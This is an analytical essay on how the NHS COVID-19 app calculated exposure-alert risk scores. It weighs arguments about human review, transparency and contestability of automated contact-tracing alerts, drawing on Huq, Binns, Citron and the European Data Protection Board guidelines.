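# Automated contact-tracing alerts and human judgement: transparency, contestability and accountability

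## How a contact-tracing app decides to alert someone

Contact tracing means finding people who have recently been close to someone with an infectious disease and warning them, so they can get tested or avoid others before they pass it on. Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 and tracing methodologies*, trace the practice back more than 500 years, to Italian doctors who looked for the first patient in the spread of syphilis. Health services later used it against AIDS and Ebola, and from 2020 against COVID-19.

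In traditional, manual contact tracing, a health worker asks the infected person, whom epidemiologists call the index case, who they have been with, and staff then call those contacts. For COVID-19, health authorities often counted a contact as risky if it lasted 15 minutes or more at a distance of 2 metres or less. An interviewer can also ask about things this rule does not cover, such as whether the meeting took place outdoors. But people forget meetings, misjudge distances and cannot name strangers. The BBC's explainer *NHS Covid-19 app* (September 2020) gives the example of the next person in a supermarket queue, whom a human tracer might struggle to find but an app could. Tracing services were also short of staff, and Scantamburlo and colleagues cite an estimate that tracers in England typically reached fewer than half of the close contacts of people who had tested positive.

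Contact-tracing apps let two phones record that they were near each other without either owner knowing who the other was. When one owner tests positive, the other can receive an exposure alert, a message that they may have been near an infected person, often with advice to isolate or take a test. The NHS COVID-19 app, which the British government launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, is a useful example because its makers published the formula behind the alerts and epidemiologists later checked it against millions of them. More than 30 million people had downloaded the app by March 2022 (NHS, 2022). *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant et al., 2023) reports that it ran on 13 to 18 million phones each day during 2021. The paper also counts more than 20 million notifications and requests to quarantine across the UK, from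 manual tracing and apps together, with a peak above 1.5 million a week in July 2021. Manual tracers usually had information from an interview when they called someone, whereas the app's alerts appeared without anyone having looked at the case.

### From a train journey to a message

Ruth and Sam are strangers who sit near each other on a train, and both have the app. It runs on Exposure Notification, the phone software from Google and Apple that most European and North American apps used (from here on, the Google/Apple system). Ruth's phone generates a new random key every day and derives from it a series of short codes, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio. The code changes about every 15 minutes so that nobody can use it to track her. Sam's phone stores the codes it receives and the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance. It takes a reading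 of about four seconds every 3.6 minutes on average, according to the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020), a short public account of the method.

Three days later Ruth has a cough and tests positive. If she booked the test through the app, the result arrives there automatically; otherwise she types in a code. The app then asks whether she will share her keys. If she refuses, the process stops and Sam gets no alert. If she agrees, her phone sends the keys and the date her symptoms began to a central server, which adds the keys to a list that every phone with the app downloads roughly every two hours.

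Sam's phone now checks whether any of its stored codes came from a key on the list, and finds that some did. From its own record of the encounter, it calculates a risk score based on how close the two phones were, for how long, and how infectious Ruth probably was that day. If the score is above a threshold, a message appears on the screen. Google and Apple supply the matching, but the NHS sets the criteria for an alert, as the Department of Health and Social Care explains in its guidance page *NHS COVID-19 app*.

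### Who can see the contacts

All the matching and scoring in this sequence happens on Sam's phone. The British government at first chose the opposite design.

In a centralised design, a server calculates who should be alerted. *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020) describes the first NHS app as it stood in May 2020. A user who reported symptoms, without yet having a test result, uploaded their recent history of encounters to a database, where an algorithm gave everyone they had met a risk score. Because the server stored the links between people, the designers could also plan to withdraw alerts. If the user later tested negative, the server would recalculate each contact's score without that user's contribution and release anyone whose score fell below the threshold. An official with access to such a database could also,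 at least in principle, look up the encounter behind an alert.

In a decentralised design, the index case uploads only their own identifiers. An infographic from NCSC, the British government's cyber-security centre, shows that each phone then downloads the list of identifiers and works out whether to alert its owner, whereas in a centralised design the central database assesses the risk of each interaction. The Google/Apple system is decentralised. Ruth's keys reach the server without her name or any list of the people she sat next to. Sam's phone does send the health service some data for statistics, including measurements of the encounter once it has produced an alert, but Ferretti and colleagues explain that these data carry no unique identifier for Sam and nothing about Ruth except whether her infectiousness counted as standard or high. Sam cannot find out from the app who set off the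 alert, and the department cannot identify either of them. However, no design could prevent a user who has met only one other person from knowing who it was.

The government switched designs on 18 June 2020. *The NHS COVID-19 app (Early October 2021 release)* (2021), NHS Test and Trace's impact assessment of the app's risks to users and its safeguards against them, explains that the original app had not been reliable enough in testing, and that the Google/Apple framework offered the best chance of a working app while collecting the minimum of data. The plan for withdrawing alerts also changed. In the later app, a negative follow-up test could end Ruth's own isolation, but it did not cancel Sam's alert.

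### The score

The app divides an encounter into windows of at most 30 minutes and scores each one separately. Ferretti and colleagues give the formula:

risk score = proximity score × duration within the window × infectiousness score

The proximity score is constant at any distance below 1 metre. Beyond that it falls with the square of the distance, to a quarter at 2 metres and a ninth at 3. The infectiousness score is zero, standard or high, depending on when the encounter took place relative to the start of the index case's symptoms (or to the date of the positive test, if there is no symptom date). High counts two and a half times as much as standard. According to the NHS account, the infectious period runs from two days before the first symptoms to ten days after.

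To make the scores easier to read, Ferretti and colleagues scale them so that 15 minutes at 2 metres from a case of standard infectiousness, the typical rule in manual tracing, scores exactly 1. With duration in minutes, and both standard infectiousness and the proximity score below a metre set to 1, that encounter gives 15 × ¼ = 3.75 before scaling, so the scaling divides every score by 3.75. The highest score a window can have is then 30 × 1 × 2.5 ÷ 3.75 = 20. On the same scale, the threshold was 1.11 throughout the period they studied, April 2021 to February 2022.

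Suppose Sam sat 1.5 metres from Ruth on a train for 10 minutes, on a day when her infectiousness was standard. The proximity score is 1 ÷ 1.5², or 0.444. Multiplying this by 10 and dividing by 3.75 gives 1.19, which is above the threshold of 1.11, so Sam gets an alert. If he had got off the train a minute earlier, the score would have been 1.07 and he would not have been alerted.

| Time together | Distance | Infectiousness | Score | Alert? |
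|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.5 m | standard | 1.19 | yes |
| 9 minutes | 1.5 m | standard | 1.07 | no |
| 15 minutes | 2 m | standard | 1.00 | no |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 m | high | 1.48 | yes |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 m | standard | 1.18 | yes |
| 8 hours | 3 m | standard | 0.89 in each window | no |

Fifteen minutes at 2 metres would have made Sam a contact in manual tracing, but he would have needed nearly 17 minutes at that distance to get an alert from the app. In the last row, someone who shares an office with an index case all day at a steady 3 metres goes through sixteen windows but gets no alert, because no single window reaches the threshold. The sixteen scores would add up to about 14.

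The published accounts disagree on how the app applied the threshold. According to the NHS page of October 2020, the app added up a person's scores over a whole day with the same index case and compared the total with the threshold, which would have given the office worker an alert. According to Ferretti and colleagues, who worked with the app's data from 2021 onwards, the score for a single window had to exceed the threshold. The method may have changed in between, or the earlier page may have simplified it. A user who tried in 2021 to work out from the public explanation why they had or hadn't received an alert could therefore have reached the wrong answer, and most users would have had no other explanation.

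The inputs are also less exact than the score's two decimal places suggest. According to the NHS page, signal strength depends on where on the body a person carries the phone and on the surroundings, so the 1.5 metres in Sam's case is an estimate. If the phone had estimated 1.6 metres, the score for 10 minutes would have been 1.04 and there would have been no alert. With one reading every 3.6 minutes or so, a ten-minute encounter produces about three readings, so the phone probably could not reliably tell nine minutes from ten. The score also depends on Ruth's memory. If she gives the wrong day for her first symptoms, the train journey may move from standard to high infectiousness, or out of the infectious period.

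The NHS score is still a fixed formula that anyone could calculate by hand. A team around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a Canadian research institute, designed a more ambitious app named COVI. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, its machine-learning model would have predicted the probability of infection from Bluetooth contacts and the user's symptoms, existing health problems and demographic details. The NHS score used none of those personal details.

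### What the score leaves out

The designers knew that the risk of infection depended on more than distance, time and infectiousness. The formula that Briers and colleagues published in May 2020 included a term for personal attributes, such as age or the severity of symptoms, and another for context, such as whether the contact took place indoors. They fixed the personal weighting at 1, so it had no effect. More than a year later, NHS Test and Trace listed five factors in the risk of infection but still held two of them, age and the indoor or outdoor setting, at the same default for all users. It cited privacy and the limits of Bluetooth, since a phone cannot determine from a radio signal whether its owner is indoors or outdoors.

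The calculation also leaves out masks and screens. Under the terms of use in the NHS's *Our policies*, users had to pause contact tracing when they worked behind a Perspex screen, wore medical-grade protective equipment in a health or care job, or left their phone in a locker, and switch it on again afterwards. A cashier who forgot to pause it could get an alert for a customer on the other side of the screen. Walls are a similar problem, because Bluetooth estimates of proximity do not always detect a barrier between two people.

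Ferretti and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it lacked context such as the setting, immunity and ventilation. They found that higher scores were associated with more infections, but the risks they report are averages over these unknown circumstances. In their example, poor indoor ventilation raises the true risk without changing the score.

Sam's score of 1.19 could describe quite different situations. He might have spent those ten minutes in a closed compartment with Ruth coughing, or on a park bench 1.5 metres from her in a strong wind. He might also have been in the flat next door, if the wall between their phones let the signal through at the same strength. Only in the last case is the alert false, meaning that it went to somebody who had no real exposure. On the park bench, Sam had a real exposure, if a slight one, and he may well escape infection, as most people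 with a real exposure did. The alert may then feel false after days at home, but it isn't, because the exposure was real.

### The message

Sam sees none of this. In October 2020 the alert stated that the app had detected contact with someone who had coronavirus, and continued, "Please stay at home and self-isolate to keep yourself and others safe" (Digital Health, *NHS Covid-19 App updated to fix disappearing exposure alerts*, 2020). The app started a countdown, at that time two weeks long, and according to the BBC a negative test did not shorten it. The text gave no date, place, distance, duration or score. Scores of 1.12 and 20 were both above the threshold, and the wording would not have distinguished between them.

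The advice later became milder. In a poster, the NHS told fully vaccinated people who got an alert to take a test and to isolate only if it was positive. By October 2021, users could also declare after an alert that they were vaccinated, under 18 or medically exempt from vaccination, and the app would update its advice. The declaration changed what Sam was advised to do without changing the score.

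In the first weeks, some users also received default notifications from Google and Apple about a possible exposure, which vanished when tapped. Digital Health reported that many people found these worrying and could not tell whether they needed to isolate. An update later followed each of these notifications with a second message telling people to ignore the first.

### Where a person can come in

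People can exercise judgement when they set the threshold, before an alert goes out, and after the user questions it.

Choosing the threshold is a human decision. NHS Test and Trace calls it "a judgement", because Bluetooth cannot pick out every high-risk encounter without also catching some that carry less risk. At a threshold of 1.11, Sam's ten minutes produce an alert, but nine minutes would not. At 1.00 both would, and at 1.20 neither would. The service adjusted the figure several times, and it noted that other countries had balanced the risks of too many and too few alerts differently. But whoever sets the threshold decides for a whole population at once, without looking at individual cases like Sam's.

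Prior review would mean that a person examines Sam's case before he is told what to do. Manual tracing inherently includes this step. The NHS app had no such review for contact alerts, and adding it would have been difficult because the record of the encounter was on Sam's phone, where no official could see it. To have someone review the case before the alert, the designers would have had to send that person the details or ask Sam for them.

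The same app also sent venue alerts, which people did review before release. Users could scan a poster at the door of a pub or restaurant to record their visit. If infections turned up there, a local health protection team assessed whether it was an outbreak, and staff checked that an alert was appropriate before sending it to people who had been present. The officials were judging the venue, not each visitor. Oddly, only the milder message got this review. According to the NHS poster, a venue alert never asked anyone to self-isolate, yet nobody checked the facts behind the alert that could keep Sam at home for two weeks.

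That leaves later review, in which a person looks at the case once the user has objected. Sam could ring NHS 111, the health service's advice line. NHS Test and Trace had in mind someone who receives an alert despite having had no direct contact with anyone for a long time; the operator might then advise that they did not need to isolate or order a test. The operator relied on Sam's own account. In Northern Ireland, which had its own app, a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) states that helpline staff would have "no way of knowing with whom, where or when" the contact had happened, though users could still contest the result with them.

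People could take different views on whether a health authority may ask someone to stay at home based on a score that no person has examined and the recipient cannot see. One is that a person should always judge the case first. Another is that automatic alerts may go out with the score withheld, given how fast the virus spreads and how much privacy the design protects. A third is that automatic alerts are acceptable if people can get an explanation and question the result.

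## The case for human judgement before anyone is told to isolate

The view that a person should judge the case first had official backing before most European contact-tracing apps existed. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised governments on how to build them. Its *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* covers the role people should play in paragraphs 36 to 38.

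The Board says an app can support manual tracing but cannot replace it, because trained health staff can work out whether a close contact was likely to pass on the virus, for example when a cashier is adequately protected from customers. It says staff should also strictly supervise the apps' algorithms to limit false positives and false negatives, and that advice on next steps "should not be based solely on automated processing". Because an alert can keep someone at home until they test negative, the Board considers it necessary to be able to correct the data or the result, but only where the design makes correction technically feasible. That exception is broad enough to cover the Google/Apple system, where the record of Sam's train journey stays on his phone and the health authority has nothing it could correct.

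A week earlier, the European Data Protection Board (2020) had been blunter in a letter to the European Commission, writing that advising people on next steps should "by no means" be fully automatic. It said that only health authorities should contact individuals, after assessing strong evidence, and that users should get a telephone number or other way to reach a human agent.

The annex to the Guidelines is less strict. It is a checklist for developers, which the European Data Protection Board describes as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Under item FUNC-2, an app should relay instructions to exposed users and let them ask for advice. If they ask, "a human intervention would be mandatory". An app that followed this item could tell Sam to stay at home without anybody looking at his case, as long as he could then reach a person. That is closer to later review than to prior review, and the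 NHS app, with its advice line, would arguably have met the requirement. Another item would stop health authorities from identifying exposed users without their agreement, so no tracer could ring Sam until he had agreed to be identified.

So the Guidelines can support involving a person before any advice goes out (paragraph 36, especially alongside the letter) or on request (the annex). The Board does not argue for either at length, and its only example of what a person would add is the cashier.

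### Huq's challenge

Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks in *A Right to a Human Decision* whether there is a good reason to prefer a human decision-maker. He writes mainly about American government bodies that use machine learning to grant benefits or impose burdens, for example in welfare and bail. He points out that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the method, the data and the cut-off, much as NHS officials chose the threshold of 1.11. A right to a human decision can therefore only mean a right to human judgement after the system has classified a particular person. He looks for a reason why that timing should matter and finds none strong enough to support a general right.

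Huq answers the complaint that machines are inscrutable by arguing that other people's minds are too. Officials who are asked for their reasons afterwards may not be candid, or may not know them. Human judgement also suffers from bias and inconsistency. He would prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a tool that has sound data, meets the usual standards of performance and respects due process, privacy and equality. Officials would audit and improve the tool as a whole instead of reopening single cases. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, restates this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar verdict on the European right to a human decision, arguing that it has protected neither accuracy nor dignity and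 that the law should look for other ways to foster human agency.

Some of this applies especially strongly to exposure alerts, because the NHS score was a fixed formula and so was far easier to inspect than a tracer's impression of a phone call. But Huq thinks machine decisions are inappropriate where there is too little historical data, and in the spring of 2020 there was hardly any on how Bluetooth readings related to infection. The study that checked the NHS score against 7 million contacts used data from April 2021 onwards and came out in 2023. For the first months at least, nobody could have shown Sam that the score was well calibrated, so the case for a human check was stronger at launch than later.

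### Facts the phone cannot record

The risk from a contact, as in the cashier's case, depends on things like screens, masks and open windows, which the score does not include. The people who were there usually know about these conditions, so a trained tracer can ask them and give the answers sensible weight.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. In their ethical framework for the apps, *Digital contact tracing and exposure notification*, Ranisch, Nijsingh and colleagues (2020) note that false positives burden people who were never at risk, and that decentralised apps need manual tracing alongside them. In *COVID-19 and Contact Tracing Apps*, Lucivero, Hallowell and colleagues (2020) ask whether we can trust algorithms with public health decisions that may have critical consequences for individuals. They also concede that memory is fallible, which weakens the assumption that a tracer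 will get the facts right.

Huq mainly criticises the same argument in another setting. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check confused her record, until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that the official helped Taylor, but he objects to judging a system by her case alone, because people whom the machine classified correctly can also appeal. Some of them will lie, and the official has no easy way to tell who is honest. Adding a human check may then create more errors than it removes.

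Suppose an app alerts 1,000 people, and 100 of them had no real exposure because of a wall or a screen. Tracers ring everybody. They believe 80 of the 100 and release them, but they also release 50 of the 900 who were really exposed, because those people misremember the encounter or would rather not miss work. If one exposed person in ten has caught the virus, five infected people now have official permission to go out. The tracers have corrected more mistakes than they have made, but the mistakes are of different kinds, and whether preventing 80 needless isolations outweighs releasing five infectious people is a question for public health. The numbers released in each group depend on how well tracers tell true accounts from false ones. Huq's own evidence on this comes from sentencing and probation, so whether human reviewers judge exposure better than the score does would have to be tested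 separately.

Huq also replies that many legal rules fix in advance which facts count. A driver who exceeds a speed limit of 50 miles an hour is liable even if the road was empty, so human review of such a rule adds little. If a health authority defined a contact simply as 15 minutes at 2 metres, the cashier's screen would be irrelevant. But the NHS told users who worked behind a screen to pause the app, so it did regard screens as relevant. The score left them out because a phone cannot detect them reliably.

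The other reply is that designers should add any relevant facts a tool lacks. This is a bigger problem for the argument from context. Before showing any advice, an app could ask Sam whether he had been behind a screen or had left his phone in a locker, which would deal with his case without a tracer. By October 2021 the NHS app was already asking alerted users about vaccination and adjusting its advice to their answers.

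A better questionnaire for Sam would still miss circumstances that nobody thought to include, as well as anything only Ruth knows. She can tell a tracer that she wore a mask on the train, or that she coughed all the way. Sam can't, since he doesn't know who she was. A manual tracing service can hear from both of them, but when an app matches contacts on the phone, no one gets both accounts.

### Judging Sam's own case

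Even if human tracers were no more accurate than the score, there might still be something wrong with asking Sam to stay at home for two weeks because his encounter belongs to the class that scores above 1.11. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) calls the missing element individual justice, the notion that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes it as the idea that people deserve treatment "as unique individuals". An algorithm generalises however many details it takes in, so Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

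For exposure alerts, the argument for human judgement needs three premises: that the authority owes Sam a judgement of his own case when it asks him to isolate for two weeks, that a formula can only place him in a category, and that a person can do more than categorise him.

Huq disputes all three. The state often acts on generalisations, and few people object. Seat-belt laws and school vaccination requirements rest on evidence about whole populations, and he sees no reason why such evidence should be too poor for predictions about individuals. Nor is it obvious that a machine ignores the individual. Its designers can give it information about a person's own conduct, while a human official may rely on statistics.

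Huq does allow for one difference, with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend's belief would have changed but the owner's wouldn't. Huq thinks this matters when the state blames or punishes someone for a past act, and much less when it makes a prediction.

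An exposure alert contains both kinds of evidence. Sam's phone picked up Ruth's signal because the two phones were near each other, so the evidence of contact is about him, rather like the friend's glance at the screen. The step from contact to infection rests on odds, like the owner's guess. But nobody is blaming Sam, and on Huq's view he has no special complaint about the odds.

I don't think this disposes of Binns's point, which does not depend on which kind of evidence is more accurate.

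The case for human judgement concerns how the authority treats Sam. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) similarly argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Pointing to the flaws in human judgement does not answer this concern.

The argument for human judgement is weakest in assuming that a person will judge the individual case. A tracer who reads out the rule of 15 minutes at 2 metres, and has no power to depart from it, puts Sam in a category just as the app does. The officials who approved the NHS's venue alerts did not judge individuals either. Individual justice therefore requires a tracer with discretion, but Binns recognises that discretion can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, and that people may not receive it equally. If one tracer releases a cashier and another keeps a colleague from the next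 till at home, both have had individual attention, but the second has good reason to feel unfairly treated.

### Notice and a hearing

An older legal argument for involving a person is that a state should not burden someone without notice and a chance to reply. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron applies it to American agencies that let computers end people's welfare benefits, identify parents who supposedly owe child support, or keep passengers off planes.

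She refers to two tax cases that help to classify exposure alerts. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that people facing a special tax had a right to due process because the city based the tax on facts particular to each of them. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it found no such right against a tax that applied across the board. A national lockdown resembles the across-the-board tax because it falls on everyone, and nobody gets a hearing even though the burden is heavy. An alert singles Sam out because of something that happened to him on a train, so his position is closer to that of the Denver taxpayers. The argument assumes that the alert imposes a burden, but the app is voluntary and its message may be only advice.

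Citron argues that automation can make a hearing worthless even when it remains formally available. Poor notice discourages people from asking for one. Some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a result, so nobody can review it, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Programmers also change rules when they translate them into code. Sam faced similar problems. His alert gave him the outcome without the facts, and the NHS 111 operator had no record of the encounter. The conflicting accounts of the threshold could also have led him to prepare the wrong objection.

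Huq concedes that it is hard to make sense of a "hearing" with no natural person to listen or read, but he resists the idea that more process is always better. He quotes Judge Henry Friendly, who observed that procedural safeguards use up limited resources and that at some point the cost outweighs the benefit. Huq calls process beyond that point "undue process".

Citron, by contrast, points out that the cost-benefit test American courts apply makes the expense of working out how a system reached its result look excessive in any one case, even if the same flaw affects thousands of people. Part of her remedy is a form of quality control she calls inquisitorial, in which the agency itself looks for errors instead of waiting for individuals to prove them. This is similar to the audits Huq wants, and to the regular reviews by independent experts that the European Data Protection Board asked for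 in paragraph 37. Citron and Huq differ over whether Sam should have a hearing as well. Audits can show how often the score misleads people, but not whether there was a wall between Sam and Ruth.

### Someone to talk to

A tracer who rings Sam can help him in ways unrelated to correcting the score. She can calm him down, find out whether he has anyone to bring him food, and notice that he has misunderstood when the two weeks began. The argument from care is that an authority which asks for isolation should offer this help, that people often need it, and that a message on a screen is a poor substitute. The European Data Protection Board seems to have had a similar idea in mind when it wrote that apps exist so that exposed people "can be alerted and taken care of". Ranisch and colleagues ask whether an app's design minimises confusion and stress, and the NHS app's early notifications, which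 vanished when users tapped them, did badly by that test.

People may also be more likely to isolate if they have talked with someone. Huq mentions research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links the chance to be heard by an official with greater compliance afterwards, though he notes that others have recently challenged the evidence. He is generally unsentimental about human contact, and suspects that once machines can give better explanations, the demand for a person is "little more than an aesthetic preference". Giving officials more room for empathy also lets them act on prejudice, and he cites Britain's National Health Service as proof that an institution can be humane without immediate human contact in each decision.

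He adds that dealing with a machine can be better for a person's dignity, because it does not judge them. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot have reported finding it easier to talk to for this reason. Someone who caught the virus at an illicit party, or who would rather not tell a stranger from the council how they spent an evening, may well prefer the app.

These are good objections to making everyone talk to an official, but they give little reason not to offer a call to people who want one. A well-calibrated score may estimate risk better than a tracer, but a man who lives alone and has no food in the house needs help that a score can't provide.

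### Does the judgement have to come first?

Later review would answer most of the argument from context. Sam knows that there was a wall or a screen and can say so after the alert as well as before it, though he would spend some hours or days at home first. But he cannot supply Ruth's side of the story. Later review also helps only those who ask for it, and Huq points out that these are likely to be people with more money, knowledge or social standing. Prior review avoids this problem because it reaches everybody.

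The argument from care requires only a call soon after the alert, not review in either form. The caller need not have the power to withdraw the alert.

Due process is less clear-cut. In Citron's account, the traditional procedures begin when an agency gives reasons for what it intends to do, which suggests that Sam should hear the reasons before being told to isolate. But an infected person may pass on the virus while waiting for a hearing, whereas a wrongly alerted person regains their freedom as soon as someone corrects the mistake. A prompt hearing after isolation begins therefore seems a fair compromise, if the person conducting it can see the facts and change the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021) take a similar approach in *The Right to Contest AI*, proposing an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of the system as a whole.

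The argument from individual justice supports prior review most strongly. If the authority wrongs Sam by asking him to isolate before anyone has considered his case, a sympathetic operator three days later can end the wrong but cannot undo it. A defender of this argument could accept later review only by treating the alert as a provisional request to stay in while somebody looks at the case, which is an honest description only if somebody then does so.

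The Board's wording allows a middle course, in which the app automatically tells Sam that he may have been exposed and a tracer then advises him what to do. If the app's message asks him to stay at home until the tracer calls, it is already an instruction to isolate, with a review to follow. If it leaves him free to go out, any delay in the call gives the virus time to spread.

The length of the wait would depend on the number of staff. At the July 2021 peak of 1.5 million notifications and requests to quarantine a week, a ten-minute call for each would have taken 250,000 hours, or about 7,100 people working 35 hours a week, not counting unanswered calls. That is a large workforce, but a national health service could conceivably assemble it in an emergency. The Google/Apple system would have been the harder obstacle, because tracers could have phoned only the users who had agreed to give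 the health service their number.

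## The case for automatic alerts that do not show the score

The epidemiologists whose work led to the NHS app thought an app should remove the wait for a tracer. In their view, a health authority may alert Sam without anyone looking at his case because the virus spreads faster than staff can work and there are too many contacts to check. An automatic alert also means that nobody needs to know who Sam is, and he remains free to judge the advice for himself. Most of these arguments do not address whether to hide the score from him. The designers of COVI, the Canadian machine-learning app, gave reasons for hiding it as well.

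### Infection before symptoms

The argument from speed dates from March 2020. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant et al., 2020) examined 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other. On average, people passed the virus on five days after catching it, while symptoms took about five and a half days to appear, so many people infected others before they felt ill. The paper estimated the share of transmission that happened before symptoms at 37% from the 40 pairs and 55% from a mathematical model of the epidemic's early growth in China, and concluded that it was between a third and a half.

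In the model, each infected person infects two others on average. That figure is the sum of 0.9 infections before symptoms begin, 0.8 afterwards, 0.2 through contaminated surroundings and 0.1 from people who never develop symptoms. An epidemic shrinks only when the total falls below 1. If health services isolated everybody as soon as symptoms began, they would remove the 0.8 and leave about 1.2, so the epidemic would still grow. To stop it, they also have to reach infected people who feel well.

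Suppose Ruth infected Sam on the train on a Monday and tested positive on Thursday. We can use the curve that Ferretti and Wymant's team fitted to the 40 pairs to work out how much of the harm an alert could still prevent on each day.

| Sam gets the alert on | Days since the train | Share of his onward infections still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 3 | 85% |
| Friday | 4 | 69% |
| Saturday | 5 | 50% |
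| the next Monday | 7 | 16% |

The NHS app's alerts usually arrived within four hours if the phone was switched on, according to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023), an assessment of the app's first year. In Singapore, manual tracing at first took four days, and the country's app helped to cut that to under two, according to *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues), a review by people who had worked on apps in several countries. With a four-day delay, Sam's alert would arrive the following Monday, after he had caused most of the infections he was going to cause.

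This is a strong argument for letting phones find the contacts, but a weaker one against prior review, because the paper compares an app with tracing by interview. An interviewer has to reach Ruth, help her remember her week, and then find Sam, whose name she doesn't know. A reviewer checking an alert that a phone had already produced would do none of that. The need for speed rules out prior review only if alerts have to wait in a queue. On the figures in the table, an alert sent after a ten-minute check on Thursday would prevent almost as many infections as one sent immediately. A day in a queue would reduce the number prevented by about a fifth, and two days by about two fifths.

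Ferretti and colleagues also wanted officials to be able to override the algorithm's advice when they had more specific evidence. In their proposed design, the signals passed through a central server. They asked for a transparent algorithm that outsiders could audit. The Google/Apple system works out the result on Sam's own phone, leaving no obvious way for officials to override it.

### The queue

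If each review took ten minutes, reviewing the 1.5 million notices a week at the July 2021 peak would have required about 7,000 full-time staff. That overstates the extra staff needed for the app alone, because the 1.5 million includes contacts the manual service was already handling.

The burden looks much lighter when averaged over a year, but the alerts arrived in waves. Kendall and colleagues count about 7 million alerts from the app between September 2020 and September 2021. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 1.2 million hours, which about 600 full-time staff could have covered if the alerts had arrived evenly. Working 37.5 hours a week, those staff could review 135,000 alerts. In a week with four times that number, three quarters of the users would still be waiting at the end, and the next week's alerts would join the queue behind them. A health authority would have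 to keep thousands of trained reviewers idle between waves or accept delays at the peaks, when an alert matters to the most people.

Kendall and colleagues found that manual tracing in England reached fewer contacts per index case when case numbers were high, even though the service was gradually bringing in automatic forms and text messages. The app could process any number of positive tests.

Some evidence also suggests that fewer alerts go out when staff must act first. At first, many authorities using the Google/Apple system had contact tracers phone each index case with a code, which the person needed before the app would warn anyone. Masel and colleagues report that the tracers were overwhelmed and that failure rates were extremely high. In Washington State, the number of codes used rose from 1.8% to 9.6% of recorded cases after an automatic text message replaced the call. Passing on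 a code is simpler than judging whether Sam was behind a screen, so this probably understates the problem for prior review.

An app also finds contacts that manual tracing could not. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analysed millions of contacts from Norway's first app, which covered an eighth of the adult population. They estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts the app found could not have been identified by manual tracing.

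### Nobody needs to know who was alerted

Manual tracing gives an official a list of Ruth's friends and colleagues, whereas with the Google/Apple system nobody at the health service knows that Sam has had an alert. Anyone reviewing the alert before it was sent would have to know about it, and would also need the details of the encounter. *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020), the design document for the Canadian app, argues that keeping people out of the process reduces the risk of a breach or of a government misusing the data. It adds that people who do not trust an app are unlikely to install it, and an app with few users warns hardly anyone.

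The evidence for that last step is mixed. Masel and colleagues cite surveys in which 20% to 25% of people gave privacy as a reason for not installing an app, but they find that trust in government predicts use more strongly and consistently. In Singapore, more than 90% of people adopted an app that gave the health authorities more information, even before it became compulsory for entering public places. In England and Wales, where the design kept such information from officials, only an estimated 40% to 55% of users who tested positive agreed to let the app warn their contacts.

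A decentralised design does not guarantee that an infected person's identity stays secret either. In their white paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a hotel with 1,000 rooms and ten phones running a contact-tracing app. Ten phones give 1,024 possible combinations, so the staff can switch on a different combination outside each room at night. If an alert later reaches only the first, third and fifth phones, for example, the staff know which guest was infected. Bengio and colleagues treat leaks of this kind as inherent in automatic tracing and ask users and governments to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

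In *Ethics of instantaneous contact tracing using mobile phone apps*, Parker, Fraser and colleagues (2020), all four of whom had also co-written the 2020 modelling paper, make the ethical case for accepting some loss of privacy. They find it hard to defend either never giving up any privacy in a pandemic or giving it all up for any reason. They accept an intrusion if it is necessary or much more effective than the alternatives, with limits on its scope and duration. On that test, privacy alone does not rule out a reviewer who sees the details of Sam's case, but the loss of privacy has to be weighed against whatever the reviewer would add.

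Privacy is also a much weaker reason for hiding the score than for leaving out a human reviewer. Sam's phone already holds the score and the record of the encounter, so showing them to him would not reveal anything to officials. Only Ruth's privacy could be a reason to keep them from him, and the number 1.19 on its own would reveal almost nothing about her. The time of the contact could identify her, and it is harder to decide how much of that Sam could safely see. Masel and colleagues criticise the Google/Apple system for putting privacy before autonomy, because it hid from users a time of exposure that was on their own phones and did not let them pass their data to health authorities even if they wanted to.

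### Free to judge the advice

In England, someone whom NHS Test and Trace told directly to isolate had a legal duty to do so. *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*, a study of British users, explains that an alert from the app created "no legal duty". A defender of automatic alerts can therefore argue that Sam judges his own case before he isolates. He knows whether he wore a mask and whether the train window was open, and the score includes neither.

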